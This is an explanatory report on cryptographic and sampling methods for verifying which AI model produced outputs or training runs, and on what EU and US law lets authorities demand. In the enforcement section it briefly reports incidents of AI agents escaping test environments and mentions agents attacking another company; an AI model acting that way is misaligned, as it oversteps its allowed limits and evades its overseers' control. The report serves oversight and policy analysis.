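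Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU in tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

Older systems were much slower. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token for ZKTorch, a general tool for proving the output of AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for another system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens on Maverick. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2 on ordinary processors.

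In the table, the FlashProve time is calculated from its speed of 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, and dashes mark figures left out of the comparison.

| Proof | Model and weights | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 s | – | – |
| ZKTorch, cited in *DiFR* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | – | 2,646 s | – | – |
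| zkLLM, in Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | one pass through the model | – | 388 s | 2.4 s | 0.18 MB |
| Liang and colleagues | Largest model tested, 13 billion | 512 | – | 131 s, plus about 30 min to commit to the weights | – | – |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 19 s | 141 MB |
| FlashProve, in Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | one H100 GPU | about 220 s | 17 s per request | 18.8 MB per request |
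| Wang, one matrix product only | DeepSeek-V3, 3.7 million of 671 billion | 24 | desktop workstation | 204,138 s | 0.3 s | about 0.03 MB |

Proving a benchmark score takes roughly

number of prompts × tokens per prompt × proving time per token.

A test with 1,000 prompts, each 1,000 tokens long including the answer, has a million tokens. Proving them would take 84 years at ZKTorch's speed and about two and a half hours on one GPU at FlashProve's. A reader would have to download 18.8 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in about a quarter of an hour on 24 processor threads. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving a million tokens through the 32-billion-weight model would cost about $16.

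The formula can greatly overstate how long proving takes for a system that proves a whole text at once. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 23 days to make the commitments. That estimate comes from multiplying the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. But once the answer exists, a single pass can process all its tokens, and the owner needs to commit to the weights only once. Longer texts also spread some of the work over more tokens. In the GPT-2 tests, proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

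### What the two new systems prove

FlashProve can show an evaluator that the model they tested is the one customers receive, which the Google pilot could not. The proof hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic measured proving at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, so it is impractical for every commercial answer because a company would have to multiply its computing power accordingly. The extra GPU time hardly matters for an audit of a few thousand answers.

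FlashProve's more serious limits concern which answers it can cover. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, while an AI agent may process many thousands. By default, each proof checks a single token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also assumes the model always picks its most likely token, whereas most chatbots choose partly at random.

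Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising, because if the ordinary and whole-number versions disagreed 7 per cent of the time, independently at each position, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout. A company that wants strict proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number model rather than add proofs to its present service.

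FlashProve's commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. The owner then has to prepare a new one, which takes about 39 minutes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposed extension for commercial services, removes this limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

Solberg's system covers more of what a customer receives. It proves every token of a reply, where the model stopped, and any random choices, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, which gives the owner of such a model a reason to limit the number of proofs. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. For example, a customer could use it to check that a cloud company runs the open model it advertises.

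The developers of both systems measured them themselves and have published their code, so others can repeat the tests. FlashProve's designers verified the protocol using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't promise that the fast software matches the verified version exactly. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels these figures as early results.

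### The claim to cover DeepSeek-V3

Wang's November 2025 paper presents ZK-DeepSeek as a fully verifiable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and is larger than the model FlashProve covered a year earlier. However, the paper does not prove a complete answer. It times only eight components, on an input of 24 tokens, and together they took 3.3 days on a workstation.

One matrix product accounts for 57 hours of that. The attention step in each of the model's layers has eleven such products of various sizes, and the paper gives no time for a whole layer or for the whole model. The claim to cover DeepSeek-V3 rests on the design, which divides each component into small pieces, proves them separately and merges the proofs. This may well work, but nobody has reported a complete proof.

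About 95 per cent of the time for the matrix product went into proofs about its 3.7 million weights. If that time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same workstation would need roughly 1,100 years for all 671 billion weights. Wang expects a version that runs on GPUs to be several orders of magnitude faster. A thousandfold speedup would cut that to about a year.

Wang also writes that the owner can reuse the proofs about the weights, so later answers would take much less computation to prove. However, the shortcut for matrix products is secure only if the owner doesn't know z before fixing the result, and reusing a proof about the weights seems to require reusing z. In the small example above, an owner who knew that z was 10 could change 43 to 44 and 22 to 12 without changing the total of 54,539. The paper doesn't explain how to prevent this.

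### Two assessments of the available methods

In September 2026 Ansari used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to assess twenty ways of governing AI systems in use. None of the four companies offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output, and none cryptographically signed evaluation results. Ansari rated these proofs "Requires R&D", a category for methods that lack key components and are roughly five to ten years from use.

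The company documents date from May 2026, before FlashProve, so the rating may now be too pessimistic about the technology. The finding about products still seems to hold, because Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare full proofs with cheaper methods. They measured the first three rows below on a logistic regression and took the others from earlier work, so the table gives only a rough comparison:

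| Method | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0047 ms per decision | The owner |
| Proof of every decision | 594 ms per decision | The cryptography |
| Proof of a random 1 per cent of decisions | 5.7 ms per decision on average | The cryptography and the sample |
| Secure enclave, image models | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time | The chip maker |
| Joint computation, image model | 30 s per image and gigabytes of traffic | That the parties do not collude |

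Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits of individual decisions, where an auditor may want to check the evidence months later. They recommend samples for a continuous stream of decisions, and enclaves where the auditor is willing to trust the hardware. The advice is sensible, but we can learn little from their tests of very small samples. They sampled decisions at a rate of one in 1,000 from streams of only 300. For a small neural network, the sampled runs used slightly fewer resources on average than running the model with no protection, which suggests that the test produced no proofs.

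### Recomputing a random few

Sampling also works without zero-knowledge proofs if a checker can repeat the owner's calculations. The owner first commits to all its answers by hashing them in pairs repeatedly until one hash remains, which it publishes. The checker then picks a few answers at random, and the owner reveals each one along with the hashes that connect it to the published hash. With a million answers, each revealed answer needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

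The checker runs the model on the chosen prompts and compares the results. If a share f of the answers is false, the probability that n checks miss all of them is

(1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the answers are false, 300 random checks miss them all with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. As in ZkAudit's censorship audit, the total number doesn't matter, so 300 checks are enough for a benchmark with 10,000 questions or 10 million. This is useful for published scores, because false answers to 1 per cent of the questions can raise a score by at most 1 percentage point. If only 0.1 per cent of the answers are false, the checker needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

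Sampling is good at catching a company that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but bad at finding a single altered answer. If one answer in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. So a customer who suspects that someone tampered with her loan decision needs that decision checked.

As with AudiFair's test cases, the answers to recompute must be chosen after the commitment. Otherwise, the owner could use the right model for those answers and one that takes less compute for the rest.

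### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) applied this idea to training in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a model's owner convince a checker which data produced the model, whether or not it is a cryptographic proof.

The owner records the training data in the order used, the training code, and checkpoints of the weights, and commits to this record. The checker picks a random segment of the training run, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The owner also has to commit to the random seed in advance.

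A second test requires less computation. A model fits examples unusually well for a short time after being trained on them. If the owner claims to have used a set of examples in a segment, the checker can test whether the model does better on them at the next checkpoint than it otherwise would. This can expose data that the owner listed but never used.

Such checks could support laws that set stricter rules for models trained with computing power above a threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that these thresholds currently depend on companies' own reports. A verified training record would show how much computation went into the model, though a company could still hide a separate training run.

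Recomputing samples takes little compute only if the owner divides the run into many segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, of which 10 are false. A checker would have to repeat about 260 of them, roughly a quarter of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. With 100,000 segments and the same share of false ones, about 300 would be enough, or 0.3 per cent of the run. But the owner would have to store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 1.4 petabytes, not counting the other values needed to resume training.

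A few false segments could also be enough to teach a model a hidden behaviour, and a small random sample would probably miss them.

### Small differences between machines

The checker can't simply compare hashes, because two computers may get different results from the same calculation. Computers round fractions after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

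GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they handle together. Because of rounding, the order slightly changes the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then differ too. An honest owner could therefore fail a check that requires the recomputed text to match exactly.

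The checker can keep one disagreement from affecting the rest of the comparison by giving its copy of the model the owner's complete answer and testing whether each token was a plausible choice, given those before it. *DiFR* develops checks of this kind that allow for numerical differences. TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, instead compares fingerprints of the model's intermediate results.

Any tolerance can also let a dishonest owner cheat undetected. For example, the owner could run a compressed model, which takes less compute and often chooses the same tokens as the original. The checker has to set a limit that honest machines rarely exceed but a compressed model usually exceeds. Telling them apart may take many tokens, because a single suspicious token is weak evidence.

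The problem is worse in training, because small differences build up from step to step. Starting each check from a committed checkpoint keeps them from accumulating over the whole run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way for the checker to get an identical result on a different GPU. The owner calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded borderline values, so the checker can round them the same way.

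Owners can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this slows its training by only about 5 per cent. If such software became standard, checkers could go back to comparing hashes.

### Who sees the secrets

The checker needs the model's weights to recompute an answer, and the training data, the code and two checkpoints to recompute a training segment. Recomputation avoids most of the computing that a proof requires, but it gives up the secrecy that was the reason for using a proof.

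Anchuri and colleagues reduce how much the owner has to reveal by having the owner commit to every intermediate result of a calculation, then open a few random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof for Llama 2. But the 3.4-megabyte proof includes the weights along the opened paths, so repeated checks would gradually expose the model. A path also covers only a small part of the network, so a change to a few weights could easily go undetected.

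The owner can avoid revealing anything by proving the sampled answers in zero knowledge, as *IMMACULATE* proposes. Proving 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 45 minutes at FlashProve's speed. Joint computation is another possibility. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Priveri, which combines joint computation with hidden test inputs and takes 22 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

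No comparable method exists yet for training the largest models. Checkers would have to recompute segments of the training run on computers that both sides have inspected and neither controls alone. The owner would bring the data and checkpoints on encrypted drives, the checker would bring the program, and only a pass or fail result would leave the building. Both sides would then watch the operators erase or destroy the drives.

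An enclave is a small version of this arrangement, but it relies on the chip maker instead of guards and inspections. Neutral ground for a large model would need a substantial data centre. For example, if a training run used 10,000 GPUs for 100 days, repeating 0.3 per cent of it would take 100 similar GPUs a month.

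## What European and American law lets an authority demand

An auditor can use the techniques described so far only if the model's owner agrees to take part. A public authority can compel an owner to cooperate, and may then have to decide whether to accept a proof or insist on seeing the model itself.

The European Union's AI Act does not oblige an authority to accept a proof in place of access. One of its introductory recitals mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data, but to protect personal data in training rather than to inspect a finished model. However, two articles allow an authority to use more intrusive checks only when milder ones have fallen short. A model's owner with a good proof could cite either article to argue that the authority needs nothing more.

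### General-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. These models can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company for the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot tell whether companies meet their obligations without reliable information.

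Under Article 92, the AI Office may also test a model itself, either to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

If the AI Office doubts a company's reported test scores, the company could answer with a zero-knowledge proof that its committed model achieved them. It could then argue that this information is sufficient, so the AI Office has no ground to test the model for compliance. The AI Office would first decide whether the information is sufficient, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The company couldn't use this argument against an investigation of systemic risks, because Article 92 allows such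 an investigation even when the information is sufficient.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission may ask for all the access the company's own employees have, and more. It chooses the technical means and the deadline, and the company must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which gives a company some room to object to a request for weights when a few thousand test questions would be enough.

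On paper, these powers exceed any access that evaluators negotiated with AI companies in 2026. For example, Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from METR's embedded team, but the Commission could obtain them by requesting the source code. However, Article 92 covers access to the model, not interviews with staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate power to interview people and inspect premises. That power applies to AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. These include systems built by the maker of the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot.

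The implementing regulation also protects the evaluators' secrets by letting the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that could record what they do. The Commission would have to trust the company to obey, whereas an enclave run by someone else could give it technical evidence that nobody had copied its questions. The Dailymotion form of remote execution would fit these rules badly, because the company's staff read every query and could reject it.

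### Hiring tools and other high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services. National market surveillance authorities will check most of them. Under Article 74, a company must give these authorities full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their tasks. The access may be remote where appropriate, so the data could stay on the company's servers, but officials would still see the data itself and not just a result calculated from it.

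Source code has stronger protection. An authority needs to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and audits based on the company's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

If the maker of a hiring tool gave an authority a fairness certificate like AudiFair's, the authority would have to explain why it still needed the code. It might have a good reason if, for example, it suspected that the company's software rejected some applicants before their details reached the model. The certificate wouldn't cover those rejections, but the source code could reveal them.

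Article 74 does not mention model weights. A neural network's source code may be short and show little of what the network has learned, so an authority with only the code could be missing the most important part. A company and an authority could easily disagree about whether the weights count as source code, documentation or neither.

No authority will need to settle this soon. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

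### What happens to a secret after the authority has it

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials who receive a company's secrets to keep them confidential. Margoni and King (2026) point out that this protection is limited because the article is subject to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which allows lawful disclosure and disclosure in the public interest. They describe a graduated system in which a few recipients get sensitive information under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets the information it needs to hold companies to account. For example, companies must publish a summary of their training content, but not the content itself.

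Confidentiality here depends on promises backed by law. Independent experts who test a model for the Commission must commit to confidentiality and maintain security procedures, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

People outside the Commission can also see secrets in its files. If the Commission formally accuses a company of breaking the rules, the company has a right to see the evidence, and its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read unredacted documents in the file, some of which may come from competitors. The experts may not pass the contents on, even to the company that hired them, and must tell the Commission if they take a job with a company in the same market within three years of the investigation. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document. If a competitor had supplied a proof instead of the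 document, the file would not contain the competitor's secret.

The Commission's independence rules could exclude some of the people best qualified to do the testing. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company concerned or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire all have such contracts. The rule does not automatically bar them, and the Commission can also turn to its 60-member scientific panel.

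Companies can't decide for themselves that something is too secret to share. *Trade Secrets In The AI Era* (Maienza, 2025) reports that Commission guidelines require them to justify confidentiality claims and do not accept blanket appeals to trade secrecy. It also discusses *CK v. Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the criteria, even if they were trade secrets.

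The judgment also requires a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling concerns data protection law rather than the AI Act, but it is a bad precedent for a company that wants to keep a secret from the authority as well as from the public.

### Enforcement since August 2026

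The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisors had been very cooperative until then.

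In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, their logs may be incomplete, and a proof based on incomplete logs would not give the true number of incidents.

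In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information, so it had not yet demanded access to either company's models. A company that withholds information or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

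Other organisations want the Commission to go further. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain (the think tank that tested deeper access to a model in enclaves), The Future Society, CeSIA and others. The organisations point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about computing use and evaluation results. Both suit technical checks fairly well, though nobody has yet used such checks to verify the training of the largest models without exposing the models.

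### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to inspect a model. However, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, they can apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. If it approves them, the platform has to provide the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

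LinkedIn is one of these platforms. The outside researchers who studied its recommendations in 2023 needed the company's consent. Approved researchers with a suitable question can now obtain data without that consent.

A delegated act of 2025 sets out the procedure. It allows the regulator to require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they analyse the data without taking a copy away. Such an environment may let them see individual records, which the PySyft pilots did not allow.

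A platform may object within 15 days if access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then propose another way of giving access, or other data sufficient for the research, and the regulator decides. A platform could use this procedure to offer remote queries or a zero-knowledge proof, but could not insist on either.

### Trade secrets in the hands of American agencies

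In the United States, a company that gives a secret to a federal agency cannot assume it will stay secret. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but another law can provide that authority. For example, the federal pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency reveal pesticide formulas, according to a law firm's 2024 article on Mondaq.

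That law led to the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had submitted research data to register its pesticides and argued that disclosing the data would take its property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Supreme Court agreed for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted after the law had made clear that the agency might disclose them. A company that knowingly accepts such conditions in return for the economic benefits of registration has not suffered a taking, provided the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

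An AI company's claim to compensation would depend on the wording of the law under which it handed over its material. If Congress required companies to register advanced models and announced that the agency could publish their submissions, *Monsanto* suggests that they would have little claim. If the law promised secrecy and the agency disclosed the material anyway, a company might receive money, but its competitors would still know its methods.

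Members of the public can also request an agency's documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold business information from these requesters. The information counts as confidential at least when its owner treats it as private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), a passengers' group requested documents about returning Boeing's 737 MAX to service. An appeals court ruled that general promises of transparency from the agency and Boeing had not removed the documents' protection.

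The *Flyers Rights* case illustrates a drawback of giving secrets only to an agency. The agency can check the company's claims, but everyone else has to trust the agency's conclusion. If a claim is about the result of a calculation, the company could instead give the agency a zero-knowledge proof, which the agency could publish for others to check. The agency would never hold the secret, so neither a freedom of information request nor a later change in the law could force the agency to release it.

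The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is already studying methods of this kind. On 27 March 2026, it announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and later software from OpenMined to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. One planned use is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, which requires data from real workplaces.

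The results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not require any company to take part in a test or any regulator to accept the results, but a standard could later have legal effect if a law or contract referred to it.

### Easier to require, or easier to refuse

Methods that preserve secrecy could make mandatory checks more acceptable. Maienza lists model weights, training methods and safety guardrails among the assets that AI companies protect as trade secrets, and warns that disclosure could let competitors copy them. That objection mostly disappears if an authority receives only the answer to its question. The methods could also help regulators with small budgets, because an authority that could not store a company's weights safely could still check a proof on an ordinary computer. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities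 adequate resources.

But a company could also use the same methods to resist inspection. European courts often ask whether an intrusive measure is proportionate. According to a post on the University of Oxford's law blogs (2025), Germany's Federal Supreme Court applied such a test in 2024, requiring that the disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation be suitable, necessary and appropriate. An intrusive measure is generally not necessary if a milder one would work equally well, and a company could argue that a proof is such a measure. This argument will become stronger as the technology improves.

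The risk that a company will use proofs to delay access is greatest for the source code of high-risk systems, because the authority must first exhaust other checks or show that they are insufficient. The company could offer one proof after another and claim each time that the authority had not yet exhausted the other checks. For general-purpose models, the Commission chooses the means of access and can fine a company that does not comply, so offering a proof would not by itself delay an evaluation.

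The strength of the company's argument depends on what the authority wants to know. If the Commission wants to confirm a benchmark score, the company has a reasonable case for supplying a proof instead of the weights. That case is much weaker if the Commission wants to find out why hundreds of agents attacked another company.

Lawmakers can keep the advantages of these methods without giving companies a new ground for refusal. The Digital Services Act's objection procedure is a good model because it lets a platform suggest an alternative but leaves the regulator to decide whether it is sufficient. For high-risk systems, the Commission has until December 2027 to issue guidance on when a proof is sufficient under Article 74 of the AI Act. The guidance could require a test like AudiFair's, using cases the company could not predict or choose, and evidence that the tested model is the one making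 decisions about real applicants.
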